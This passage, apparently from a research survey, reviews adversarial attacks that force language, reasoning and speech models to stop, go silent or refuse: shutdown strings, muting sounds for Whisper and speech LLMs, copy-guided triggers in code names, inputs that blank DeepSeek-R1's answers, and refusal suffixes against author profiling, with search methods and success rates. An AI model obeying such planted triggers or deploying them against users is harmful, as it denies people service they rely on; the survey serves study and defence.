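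If this is right, the published figures describe a setting that few chat users would encounter, and the template could weaken the edits in two ways. First, it probably makes the end token much less likely to begin with. The thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) explains that the low averages for unedited text, such as Guanaco's 1 in 400,000, come from tests with templates in place. A token with odds like these would rarely rank second or third.

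The template also puts text between the document and the point where the model starts writing, as an instruction after the document does. The edits may depend on being close to that point. The search changed the last word or final punctuation in all four edited prompts that Zhao and colleagues printed in the first version of their paper. For example, it changed "effects." to "effects}$." at the end of one prompt.

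The method might still work with a template. An author who knows which template the reader's software uses could run the search with that template around the text, just as the five rewriting requests were included. The resulting stop probabilities might be lower than the published ones, and the author would need to measure them.

Templates also affect what counts as stopping. *Making the Most of your Model* reports that Guanaco, which was trained on multi-turn conversations, tends to continue with further messages instead of producing the end token. The software in those tests therefore also stopped at the symbols that begin a new message. A measure based on the end token alone misses these stops and could understate how often a user would see an empty reply.

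### Why the end token is an easy target

Zhao and colleagues attribute their success to a natural tendency of dialogues to end. To test this on six of the chatbot prompts, they replaced the end token as the search target with each of the tokens ranked just above and just below it in Vicuna's predictions, and ran the search for ten rounds per target. Since all the targets started with similar ranks, starting rank could not explain a large difference in the results.

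The search easily raised the probabilities of the end token and the line break. The other tokens responded much less, and the end token overtook some that had started with higher probabilities. Zhao and colleagues call the end token and line break "sensitive tokens". They think the end token's sensitivity reflects the model's readiness to end the dialogue, and the line break's reflects a bias from training.

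A simpler possible explanation is that the end token and the line break both typically follow completed text, so an edit that makes the text look finished, or makes an answer less natural, could raise the probability of both. Their sensitivity would then again depend on the missing template. Six prompts and one model are too few to show which explanation is right.

The line break was also a usable target. In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues gave the model texts optimised for the line break and sampled replies of up to 100 tokens at a temperature of 0.7. The edits disrupted what the model wrote but did not stop it.

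Whether 15 rounds are enough for other models could depend on the starting probability of the end token. If each round doubled that probability, a text that starts at 0.1 would reach 0.8 in three rounds, but one that starts at Guanaco's 1 in 400,000 would reach only 0.08 after 15. Protecting the second text would then require more rounds or less similar replacements.

The end token's starting probability can't be the whole explanation. When measured with templates, LLaMA was about 45 times more likely than Guanaco to give an empty output, yet the search did slightly better on Guanaco. The comparison is imperfect, since the ranking could be different for bare text. LLaMA was also trained on web pages, where a text can end at any point, while *Making the Most of your Model* points out that for Alpaca and Guanaco, ending at once is always an error by the standards of their training data. Later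 models trained only on full replies to users would presumably resemble Guanaco in this respect. An author with the weights can measure the starting probability before a search by running the model once on the unedited text, inside the right template.

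## Short strings that end the output in any context

Silent Guardian needs a new search for every document. An author could instead look for one short string that stops the model after any text and add it to everything they publish. Geiping and colleagues found such strings for LLaMA-2-7b-chat, a 2023 chat model from Meta, and called the technique a shutdown attack. Other researchers have since found short sounds that do the same to speech models.

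### Searching over random contexts

The shutdown attack uses GCG with the end token as the target. It looks for the string *x* that minimises the average, over many contexts, of

−log *p*(end token | *c*<sub>S</sub> ⊕ *x* ⊕ *c*<sub>E</sub>).

Here *c*<sub>S</sub> contains the system prompt, the template's opening symbols and an instruction drawn at random from the Alpaca model's training dataset. *c*<sub>E</sub> contains the template symbols that tell the model to start its reply. Silent Guardian's variant for several requests minimises a similar average, but it edits the words of a single document. This search can alter only the added string, and the text it is added to keeps changing.

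In each round, the software draws a batch of 8 to 32 contexts and tests all 512 candidate strings on the same batch, so that a poor candidate can't win by getting easier contexts. The author has to run this search only once, but over 500 to 3,000 rounds it takes between 2 million and 49 million trial runs, as many as Silent Guardian would need for roughly 130 to 3,200 short texts.

Geiping and colleagues also restricted which tokens the string could contain. Their default set had 25,420 tokens made of ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits and common symbols). A stricter set had only the 1,582 tokens without letters. The main text shows one 16-token string from each set but does not give their success rates. Its tables of success rates cover other goals, such as making the model swear or promise a refund. An appendix gives success rates for ten shutdown strings.

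| Token set | Tokens in the set | Strings listed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 25,420 | 3 | 100% for each |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 2 | 100% for each |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 2 | 100% for each |
| Single characters | 94 | 2 | 100% and 73% |
| Words | not given | 1 | 100% |

The strings made of single characters or words are much longer than 16 tokens. According to the paper's general description of its tests, each rate comes from 50 sampled replies. Fifty successes out of 50 are strong evidence of a high stop probability. If that probability were 0.8, all 50 replies would be empty only about once in 70,000 attempts. The 73% rate is harder to interpret because it would mean 36.5 successes out of 50. Either the number of replies was different or the score, which measures overlap with the target, gave partial credit. Geiping and colleagues also don't report how many searches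 failed, so the table may list only the best strings.

These results are stronger than Silent Guardian's in one respect, because the model had its chat template and a system prompt in place. This shows that a template doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

The rates are probably high partly because the search could use any token in the set, however odd the result looked. It may also have helped that the target, the end token, is only one token long. When Geiping and colleagues made the model repeat strings of digits, longer targets generally needed longer attack strings.

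Some of the strings exploit quirks of the model's vocabulary. One ends in "Webachiv", a "glitch token", which is a fragment that entered the vocabulary from repetitive web pages but rarely appeared in the model's training data. Removing such tokens from the vocabulary would not stop the attack, because strings without letters also work.

The same kind of search can also find strings that trigger a refusal. Geiping and colleagues list several that make LLaMA-2-7b-chat refuse regardless of the preceding context, but they give no success rates for them. Many of these strings contain readable words such as "bomb" and "dangerous", presumably because safety training taught the model to refuse requests containing them.

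### Using such a string to protect a document

Unlike Silent Guardian, a shutdown string leaves the author's words intact. But the string is conspicuous gibberish, and anyone who notices it can delete it to recover the original text. If many authors used the same string, software could also find and remove it automatically.

Some of the strings contain a carriage return, a control character that moves the cursor back to the start of the line. In a display that supports it, such as a command-line terminal, the characters after it overwrite those before it, so only part of the string stays visible. This would do little to hide the string on a web page, where browsers treat a carriage return as ordinary white space. Even in a terminal, the visible part looks like gibberish.

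A string of invisible characters would be much better for an author than a visible one. Geiping and colleagues identified 64 tokens that could make up such a string, but found it hard to produce realistic attacks from so few tokens with current search methods.

It's also unclear how well the strings would work in a real document. In the tests, they came at the end of the user's message, after an instruction from a dataset of mostly short ones. An author would add the string to a text of perhaps several thousand words, and a reader might type a question after it. The search could account for text after the string by drawing random text for *c*<sub>E</sub> as well, but the shutdown experiments varied only the text before it.

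Geiping and colleagues suggest that such strings could instead be used to interrupt AI agents, and perhaps even to shut down an agent from outside if people lost control of it.

### An earlier phrase that cut translations short

A similar phrase worked on a commercial translation service. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, looked for what they called a universal suffix dropper, a phrase that would make a system drop the phrase and everything after it.

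Researchers looking for a phrase that would end the output of Microsoft's Bing translator could query the system but couldn't see its token probabilities. They collected its German translations of English sentences, trained their own model to imitate it, and used that model's gradients to search for the phrase. They added seven random tokens after each input, then changed them until the imitation model gave the same translation as it did without them, averaging the gradient over a batch of inputs.

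The resulting phrase was "kostenfrei übrigens categories ņstrian hl SM". In one example, the English input was two sentences about Donald Trump, then the phrase, then "the secret code is HX532". Bing translated the two sentences and left out the rest. Wallace and colleagues checked 100 inputs by hand. Bing dropped the phrase and the text after it in 76 of them, counting cases where it left only punctuation.

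This phrase protects the text after it, so an author would place it at the start of a passage. It worked in April 2020, and Wallace and colleagues reported the weakness to Microsoft. Shutdown strings go after the text and are meant to prevent any output.

### Muting Whisper

Speech recognition models also write tokens one at a time and stop at an end token. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for a short sound that makes OpenAI's open-weight speech model Whisper produce the end token first. Playing this sound before any recording should leave the transcript empty.

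The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples at 16,000 samples per second. The search adjusts these samples to maximise the product of the end token's probabilities over a set of training recordings. It keeps the sound quiet by limiting each sample to between −0.02 and 0.02. Raina and colleagues expect the result to sound like static, but they did not test this with listeners.

Each of eight Whisper models, with 39 million to 769 million parameters, had its own sound, trained on 5.3 hours of audiobook recordings. On 2,939 new recordings from the same collection, the sounds muted between 97.8% and 99.7%, depending on the model. Random noise of the same length muted none. The sounds failed mostly on long recordings. For the largest multilingual model tested, the recordings it still transcribed had normal transcripts averaging 43 words, compared with 17 for the muted ones. The sound shortened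 the transcripts of those longer recordings to an average of 25 words.

The sounds also worked on other kinds of English speech. On TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short clips from volunteers, they muted at least 92% of the recordings for every model. They were much less reliable when Whisper was translating foreign speech into English, as the table shows for the four multilingual models.

| Whisper model | English transcription | From French | From German | From Russian | From Korean |
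|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.6% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Base | 99.5% | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Small | 98.7% | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 97.8% | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

This test changed both the task and the language, so it can't show which of them caused the drop.

The sounds did not transfer between models. One trained on the tiny model muted 0% of recordings on the base, small and medium models, and one trained on the medium model also muted 0% on the smaller ones. Training one sound on several models at once helped only a little, since no sound worked on more than two of them. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end token having no real sound, whereas any model has to link a word like "boy" to roughly the same sound. As evidence, they found that the tokens closest to "boy" inside each model were similar across models, while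 those closest to the end token were not.

### Why audio is easier to optimise than text

An audio sample is a number, so the search can change it by a tiny amount. One gradient calculation gives the best direction for all 10,240 numbers, and the search moves them together. If the step is small, the gradient predicts the change in the loss well, so the search does not have to test hundreds of candidates as GCG does.

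As with images, many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. A longer sound gives the search more numbers to adjust, and the listener hears only a little more static.

A search for an adversarial sound can take hours or fail. Training took from 0.45 hours on an NVIDIA A100 processor for the smallest Whisper models to 8.4 hours for the largest ones tested. For two of the models, Raina and colleagues had to restart from different random sounds before they found one that worked well.

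### Muting speech language models

In speech language models, a speech encoder turns sound into lists of numbers, which a language model reads together with a written instruction, so a user can ask for almost any task. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested muting sounds on two open-weight models of this kind, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio-7B and IBM's Granite-Speech-8B. The table shows how many recordings the sounds muted when the instruction was "Transcribe the speech."

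| Length of sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 seconds | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

The length that worked on Whisper had almost no effect on these models. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the models' size, which is about nine times that of the largest Whisper model in the earlier tests.

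The way the software picks its output also matters. Beam search builds several possible outputs in parallel (five in these tests) and returns the one with the best overall score. Granite-Speech's default scoring favours longer outputs, which makes an empty one less likely to be chosen. Ma and colleagues did not test sampling, where the attack could mute fewer recordings than it does with greedy decoding.

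The muting sound for Qwen2-Audio also worked on tasks it wasn't trained for. Ma and colleagues trained a 3.2-second sound with the transcription instruction, then asked the model to translate the speech into French or to identify the speaker's gender. The sound muted 99.7% of the audiobook recordings in the translation task and 97.0% in the gender task. With the transcription instruction, it muted at least 92% of recordings in French, Japanese and Chinese, but only 74% in German.

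Ma and colleagues also trained sounds that mute only some speakers. One muted 92.2% of recordings of women and 14.7% of recordings of men. Another muted 92.6% of Chinese recordings and none of the English ones. They warn that someone could use such sounds to deny service to particular groups.

All these searches needed the full model's weights. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio with a universal sound optimised on its speech encoder alone, without access to the language model. They aimed to make the model produce chosen outputs, so it is an open question whether the method could also make it produce no output.

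### Newer models

No one appears to have published a universal end-token string for a text model released in 2025 or 2026. Most of the recent attacks on the end token are designed to delay it, so that the model keeps writing and wastes computing time. Thilakarathna, Sivaroopan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for such attacks in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, and *Chatter Attack* (2026) uses an added prefix to delay the end token.

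An attack that forces the end token has to succeed only at the first token, while one that delays it has to keep it unlikely at every step. If the end token had a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step, only about one output in 400 would reach 6,000 tokens. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), a study of attacks on speech language models, found that lowering the end token's score was not enough for reliable results. Also optimising for length, token choice and consistency of meaning worked better.

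The closest newer counterpart in text is a fault in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that writes out its reasoning before answering. *Process or Result?* (2025) reports that if R1 is given its own reasoning for a mathematical word problem as a new prompt, it will very likely write some reasoning and then stop without answering. This attack requires no gradients or access to the weights, but the text is long and specific to one problem. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) therefore looked for shorter texts with the same effect.

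The cause is disputed. The first explanation was that R1 produces its end-of-reasoning token too early, skips to the summary that should follow the reasoning, and puts that summary where the reasoning belongs, which leaves nothing for the final answer. *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) objects that this explanation lacked experimental support and proposes a corrected one. Other researchers have used triggers hidden in source code to make reasoning models produce the end-of-reasoning token too early.

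## Names in source code that end a reasoning model's output

Apart from DeepSeek-R1, the text models in the tests so far answer straight away. A reasoning model such as R1 writes out its reasoning first. Its output contains, in order, a token that opens the reasoning, the reasoning, a token that closes it, the answer and the end token. Software can use these control tokens to hide the reasoning or show it separately from the answer.

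A model trained to begin every output with reasoning is unlikely to stop at the first token, so an edit will usually have to make the model produce the end token at a later position. This is harder because the end token's probability there depends on everything the model has written so far, which the document's author does not control.

The effect also depends on which control token the edit makes the model produce. If the model produces the end token during its reasoning, it gives no answer, though a user who can see the reasoning still gets the part before the stop. If it produces the end-of-reasoning token early, it still answers, perhaps less accurately. That might spoil a difficult calculation but would not stop the model from summarising a document.

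### Copying a name into the reasoning

In July 2025, Yue Li, Xiao Li and colleagues, most of them at Nanjing University, proposed a way to influence these later positions. Their paper, *When LLMs Copy to Think*, considers a developer who takes code from a public repository and asks a model to summarise it or check it for security flaws. The attacker wrote the code but can't change the developer's instruction or how the software picks tokens.

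Models that reason about code tend to repeat the names in it, in phrases like "Looking at the variable v". The attacker therefore replaces a name in the code, such as a function name, with a chosen string called a trigger. When the model copies the trigger into its reasoning, the trigger becomes the most recent text, which tends to have the most influence on the next token. The copy can then make the model more likely to produce the end token, the end-of-reasoning token or the opening words of a refusal. The Nanjing researchers call this a copy-guided attack.

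In the simplest demonstration, which didn't require searching for an effective name, researchers replaced the name of a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) with the word "LOOP" repeated many times. They gave the code to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, with instructions to find vulnerabilities, summarise the code or repair it. Under each instruction, the model copied the name and then kept writing "LOOP" until it reached its length limit. This is the opposite of stopping, but it shows that a copied name can have the same effect under different instructions.

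Copying could also give an attacker several chances to end the output. If the end token had a probability of 0.3 after each copy and the model wrote the name five times, the output would stop after one of them about 83% of the time. Silent Guardian's edits give an attacker only one chance, at the first token.

A function name is a convenient place for a trigger because renaming a function does not break most programs, as long as every call to it changes too. Public functions in smart contracts are an exception because other programs call them by name. The author would have to choose the trigger before publishing the contract.

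### Four versions of the search

Let *i* be the instruction, *b* and *a* the code before and after the function name, *t* the trigger, and *p* the reasoning that the model writes before it copies the name. At the moment that matters, the model is continuing the text

*i* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *t* ⊕ *a* ⊕ *p* ⊕ *t*.

The first *t* is the name in the code and the second is the model's copy of it. The loss is −log *P*(*y*), where *P*(*y*) is the probability that the target *y*, such as the end token, comes next. An ideal trigger would have a low total loss over every instruction a user might give and every piece of reasoning the model might write. Nobody can list all of these, so *When LLMs Copy to Think* sets out four easier versions of the problem. From easiest to hardest, they are:

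1. **Copy only.** There is one instruction and one fixed piece of reasoning. The search changes only the copy of the name in the reasoning, while the code keeps a placeholder name.
2. **Matching names.** The instruction and reasoning stay fixed, but the name in the code and its copy must be the same string.
3. **Varied reasoning.** The instruction stays fixed, but the trigger has to work after 25 different pieces of reasoning.
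4. **Varied instructions.** The trigger also has to work with 25 different instructions, which makes 625 combinations.

The copy-only version can use ordinary GCG because the search changes text in just one place. For the other three versions, the researchers adapted GCG so that each replacement changes the name in the code and the copy at the same time. A token that helps in one place may hurt in the other, so the search needs replacements that help overall.

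### The test on one smart contract

The researchers ran the search on a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The trigger replaced the function name "Deposit" in a 35-line smart contract without vulnerabilities. They tried five targets.

| Target | Copy only | Matching names | Varied reasoning or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless repetition | succeeded | succeeded | not run |
| End token | succeeded | failed | not run |
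| Refusal | succeeded | succeeded | not run |
| End-of-reasoning token | succeeded | failed | not run |
| False report of a vulnerability | succeeded | succeeded | not run |

In the copy-only version, the trigger for the end token was one long name made of word fragments, including "compiler", "shooting" and "triangle". The trigger for a refusal made the model apologise and say it couldn't assist, but the model then offered to help with other parts of the code. A refusal in the middle of the reasoning may not be final, since the model can keep writing.

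With matching names, the searches for the end token and the end-of-reasoning token failed consistently. *When LLMs Copy to Think* gives no reason for this and doesn't say how many searches the researchers tried. The three targets that succeeded consist of ordinary words, while the two that failed are control tokens, which would have to interrupt a sentence right after a function name. This difference can't fully explain the failures, because searches in the copy-only version reached both control tokens. Perhaps the name's appearance in the code also matters, because the model may be more likely to follow the copied name with something similar to what follows it there.

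Matching names also made the search much slower, and a single case took about six hours on an NVIDIA A800 processor. Whenever the name in the code changes, the software has to recompute the model's internal state for all the text after it, including the reasoning. The copy-only version doesn't have to recompute anything before the copy, because that text stays the same.

The researchers estimated that the search would take 80 days with varied reasoning and over 8,000 days with varied instructions, so they ran neither. The first estimate fits the usual procedure of starting with one case and adding the others one at a time. If each stage takes six hours per case in the loss, the total for 25 cases is 6 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) = 1,950 hours, or about 81 days. The same calculation for 625 combinations gives about 49,000 days, so the second estimate may be too low.

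An author with many processors could shorten the 80 days considerably, since the trial runs within a round are independent. But more computing power might not help with the end token. A trigger that stops the model after 25 pieces of reasoning must stop it after each one, and the search with matching names found no trigger that worked for even one.

### Why the copy-only version is not a usable edit

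In the copy-only version, the trigger never appears in the code. The search inserts it directly into the model's reasoning, which the code's author can't do. A model that read the published code would copy the placeholder name instead, so the trigger would have no effect.

Putting the trigger into the code afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the text that the model reads before it starts reasoning. This changes the probabilities after the copy, so the end token may no longer be the most likely next token. The matching-names version accounts for this, so its failures are more informative than the copy-only successes.

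Even if the search succeeds with matching names, the edit may still fail, because the search assumes one exact piece of reasoning before the model copies the name. A model that samples its output will rarely write the same 50 words twice. Greedy decoding is repeatable only for the same input, and the new name could lead the model to reason differently. The model might also shorten a long, strange name, remark on it or refer to "the function" without copying it. The trigger also has to be a valid function name, and the printed trigger for endless repetition appears to contain spaces, which function names can't.

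### Ending the reasoning early while still answering

The end-of-reasoning token is much easier to produce at the start of the output. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used GCG in *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) to find ten-token suffixes that make a model open its reasoning and immediately close it. The suffix follows the user's question and can contain any tokens. The table shows results for four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on 500 mathematics problems, with a separate suffix for each problem. Changes in length and accuracy are relative to normal outputs.

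| Model size (parameters) | Skipped the reasoning | Fewest search rounds | Change in output length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 100% | 8 | −90% | −41% |
| 7 billion | 97% | 34 | −86% | −40% |
| 14 billion | 99% | 55 | −87% | −33% |
| 32 billion | 94% | 170 | −84% | −27% |

The smallest model is the one on which the copy-guided search failed to produce this token with matching names. Two differences between the tasks probably explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues could put their suffix right before the output, and an empty reasoning block at the start of an output is more natural than a control token in the middle of a sentence.

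A single suffix can also work for many questions. Zhu and colleagues optimised one on 10 of the problems, and it made the 1.5-billion-parameter model skip its reasoning on 98% of the other 490. The figure for the 32-billion-parameter model was 92%. Further training the smallest model on examples where it resumes its reasoning after an attempt to skip it lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to about 77%.

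Ending the reasoning does not protect a document from being read, because the models still answer. Reasoning matters most for hard problems, and summarising or paraphrasing a page of prose usually needs much less of it. Stopping it early can also help the person running the model. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini stop another model's reasoning once it seemed sufficient, outputs for the mathematics problems became about 70% shorter and accuracy rose slightly.

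### Inputs that leave DeepSeek-R1's answer empty

The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, has a fault that removes the answer when the prompt is R1's own reasoning about a word problem. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (April 2025) showed that R1's reasoning about plain arithmetic also triggers the fault. These prompts were easy to collect because reasoning about a random sum or product triggered it after 1.25 attempts on average.

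The tests used 25 inputs for each of the four arithmetic operations and 25 based on word problems. The researchers sent each of the 125 inputs to R1 three times, both in its original form and after another language model had shortened it. The originals averaged about 2,600 tokens for subtraction and 6,900 for division. Shortening reduced them to about 60% of their length.

The shortened subtraction inputs left the answer empty in 49 of 75 attempts (65%), compared with 33% for multiplication. All of these inputs were selected because their original versions had already worked once. If every subtraction input were equally effective, a user who tried three times would have about a 72% chance of getting at least one answer.

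Some inputs worked every time when the researchers put them both in the prompt and at the start of the model's output. An author can't use this method, for the same reason they can't use the copy-only triggers.

It's also unclear whether such an input would protect a document. The researchers tested the inputs on their own, arguing that adding an ordinary request would make little difference because the inputs are so much longer. That argument doesn't apply to a document of several thousand words. R1 can also stop early without a deliberate attack. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* cites an earlier evaluation in which very long inputs sometimes caused R1 to write incoherent text and stop before finishing its reasoning.

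*Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (May 2025) reproduces the fault and attributes the empty answer to a missing end-of-reasoning token rather than one that appears too early. Software that relies on this token to find the start of the answer would then treat the whole output as reasoning and leave the answer field empty. A user who can see the reasoning field still gets some text.

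The same paper introduced a second attack, which needs only 109 tokens. It makes R1 produce the end-of-reasoning token almost immediately, so the reasoning spills into the answer and can use up the space before R1 reaches a valid response. The researchers tested it on 150 questions from three collections, using DeepSeek's own service and a copy of R1 on another company's platform, Volcano Engine. Under the best conditions, it prevented a valid answer in 96% of cases on average. A higher limit on answer length lowers the success rate because it leaves more room for the real answer.

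This second attack is a poor way to protect a document compared with forcing an empty output, because the user still receives thousands of tokens of reasoning, which may well discuss the document's contents. The attack also depends on how a company runs the model, since DeepSeek's service and unofficial copies of R1 needed different versions of the input.

Neither paper reports that DeepSeek had repaired the original fault. In the April tests, a simple workaround was to make R1's output start with a single space, after which R1 generally answered as normal.

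## Suffixes that make a model refuse to profile an author

The attempts on reasoning models show that it is hard to force a control token in the middle of an output. A refusal, however, consists of ordinary words and can begin at the first token. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals to protect people who post online from profiling. The method appends an optimised string of tokens, or suffix, to a post without changing the author's own words.

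### Guessing personal details from ordinary posts

Attribute inference means guessing facts about an author that the text doesn't state. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commenter who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the commenter came from Melbourne, where drivers often make this turn.

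Staab and colleagues present the task to the model as a guessing game. They show it an author's comments, ask it to reason step by step and then ask for its top three guesses. They tested this on 520 Reddit profiles, which they had labelled by hand for age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels, and Llama-2-7B's matched 51%. The labelling took 112 hours, while GPT-4 processed all the profiles in under half an hour for about $20.

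Removing explicit details only partly protects an author. After a commercial tool blanked out places, names, dates and similar items, GPT-4 still got the author's location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The models rarely refused. Llama 2 answered every request, and Claude refused 2.8% of them. A suffix therefore has to produce a refusal where the model would normally answer.

Profiling has since become more capable. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three profiling methods based on GPT-4o, which succeeded on 87% to 89% of the attributes in a set of synthetic profiles. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify the people themselves. They gave an agent with web search descriptions of 338 Hacker News users whose identities they knew, with the identifying details removed.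 The agent correctly named 226 of them, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

### A search without gradients

Rejection-Oriented Perturbation Search (RPS), a method from Yan and colleagues, looks for a suffix that makes the model start its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The search allows for a surrounding prompt by placing the post and its suffix inside a profiling prompt adapted from Staab and colleagues, with instructions before and after them.

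Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that the first output token is "I". Let *p*<sub>2</sub> be the probability that the next token is "cannot" or "apologize", given that the first was "I". The score of a suffix is

*J* = log *p*<sub>1</sub> + *β* log *p*<sub>2</sub>,

where *β* sets the weight of the second token. Yan and colleagues use *β* = 5. The search then has two stages:

1. **Getting "I" as the first token.** The search starts from a suffix that a person wrote. In each round, the software picks a random position, replaces a run of tokens there with random ones from the vocabulary and runs the model. It keeps the new suffix if log *p*<sub>1</sub> has risen. The stage ends when *p*<sub>1</sub> reaches 0.8.
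2. **Turning "I" into a refusal.** The random replacements continue, but the software now keeps a new suffix if the full score *J* has risen. This stage ends when *p*<sub>2</sub> reaches 0.55.

A stage also ends after 10,000 rounds, the limit Yan and colleagues set. Each round tests one new suffix, so the two stages together take at most about 20,000 trial runs. GCG took 256,000 in the tests by Zou and colleagues. RPS ran on one or two NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics cards.

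Random replacement is a crude search method. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 30-token suffix has 960,000 possible single-token replacements, so 10,000 attempts would cover about 1% of them. The search can still make progress by keeping replacements that slightly raise the token probabilities.

This invented example from the second stage shows how strongly the weight of 5 favours the second token. The last column is the probability of the whole two-word opening.

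| Suffix | *p*<sub>1</sub> | *p*<sub>2</sub> | Score *J* | *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.80 | 0.20 | −8.27 | 0.16 |
| Candidate A | 0.95 | 0.19 | −8.35 | 0.18 |
| Candidate B | 0.40 | 0.30 | −6.94 | 0.12 |

The search would reject A, which makes the refusal more likely, and accept B, which makes it less likely. The printed algorithm also doesn't check *p*<sub>1</sub> again before it stops, so the final suffix could have a *p*<sub>1</sub> below 0.8. With *β* = 1, the score would rank suffixes by the probability of the whole opening.

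A suffix that just meets both thresholds gives this opening a probability of 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. Yan and colleagues used greedy decoding in all their experiments, so their results don't show how often sampled replies would open differently. Someone who sampled five replies at a temperature of 1 would get this opening in all five only about 1.6% of the time, although some of the other replies might be refusals in different words.

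The one suffix that the paper prints in full is mostly gibberish and fragments of computer code, but it also contains "PRIV/INFO" and the misspelt instruction "please begin with 'I applogize'". The suffix may therefore work partly as a plain request to the model, perhaps left over from the hand-written starting text. The results tables don't include the hand-written suffix on its own, so it is unclear how much the search improves on it.

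Once the search has found a suffix for one post, the author can often reuse it. According to Yan and colleagues, it either works on a new post immediately or needs only a few more rounds of search.

### How a refusal differs from an empty output

Unlike the end token, "I cannot" is only the beginning of a reply. The model might continue with "I cannot be certain, but the author probably lives in Zurich", which would get a perfect score in the search and still give the profiler the answer. RPS needs little compute because it tests only two tokens, but its score doesn't reflect what comes after them.

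On the other hand, "I cannot" is a normal way for a chat model to begin a reply, unlike the end token. Profiling also provides a plausible reason to refuse. In the printed example, Yan and colleagues asked for the income of someone who had written about cutting their own hair in Zurich. The response was "I cannot provide information that could be used to identify a private citizen." Summarising a news article offers no such reason, and Yan and colleagues tested the suffixes only against profiling.

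Zhao and colleagues expected a refusal to be a harder target than the end token. The success of RPS doesn't show whether they were right, because its suffix can contain any tokens. A fair comparison would use the same search and the same texts for both targets.

### Accuracy with the suffix alone

The main test used 525 synthetic comments, which Staab and colleagues had published in place of the real Reddit profiles. Each comment contains clues to one attribute that the model has to guess. The table shows how often the first guess was correct, and a stricter score that gives the profiler credit for guessing after a refusal. Yan and colleagues always optimised the suffix on the same model they tested it on.

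| Model | No defence | With suffix | Stricter score with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.71% | 1.71% | 14.10% |
| Llama-2-13B | 56.19% | 4.38% | 16.09% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.14% | 0% | 13.48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.71% | 6.48% | 17.59% |

All four are small open-weight models released between 2023 and early 2025. The suffix was least effective on the distilled DeepSeek model, the only one that normally reasons before it answers. RPS has no special step for such models, so the refusal must replace the usual reasoning or come at its start.

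Results on two other datasets were similar. On SynthPAI, a collection of synthetic user profiles, the suffix reduced accuracy to 0% for the three Llama models and from 41.45% to 5.64% for the distilled DeepSeek model. On real Reddit posts that Yan and colleagues collected and labelled, accuracy with the suffix was 7.14% for Llama-2-7B, 2.86% for Llama-2-13B and 0% for Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 70 labels, so 7.14% would mean five correct guesses.

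The added string can go at the beginning or middle of the text instead of the end. When Yan and colleagues optimised one for either position, accuracy on the Llama models also stayed below 5%. This matters because a profiler who collects an author's posts may put them in any order.

The suffix protects income less well than the low averages suggest. On Llama-2-13B, all the remaining correct guesses were about income or education. The breakdown by attribute lists 3.62% for income and 0.76% for education, which add up to the overall 4.38%, so these must be shares of all 525 texts. The percentages without a defence imply that 80 of the texts are about income, so the model still guessed income correctly for 19 of 80 (24%), compared with 51% without the suffix.

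### Guessing after a refusal

A profiler who gets a refusal can still pick an answer at random, so the stricter score counts each refusal as 1/*k* of a correct answer, where *k* is the number of options for that attribute. Gender has two options in these tests, so each refusal to guess gender counts as half a correct answer.

The next table shows what this score would be if a model refused every request. The published percentages imply the number of texts for each attribute, and the options come from the prompt by Staab and colleagues.

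| Attribute | Options | Texts | Expected correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 53 | 26.5 |
| Income | 5 | 80 | 16 |
| Relationship status | 4 | 63 | 15.75 |
| Education | 6 | 75 | 12.5 |
| Age, location, occupation, place of birth | open | 254 | 0 |
| Total | | 525 | 70.75 (13.48%) |

The total matches the published score for Llama-3.1-8B, so a stricter score of 13% to 18% sounds worse than it is. Most of it comes from guesses someone could make without reading the posts.

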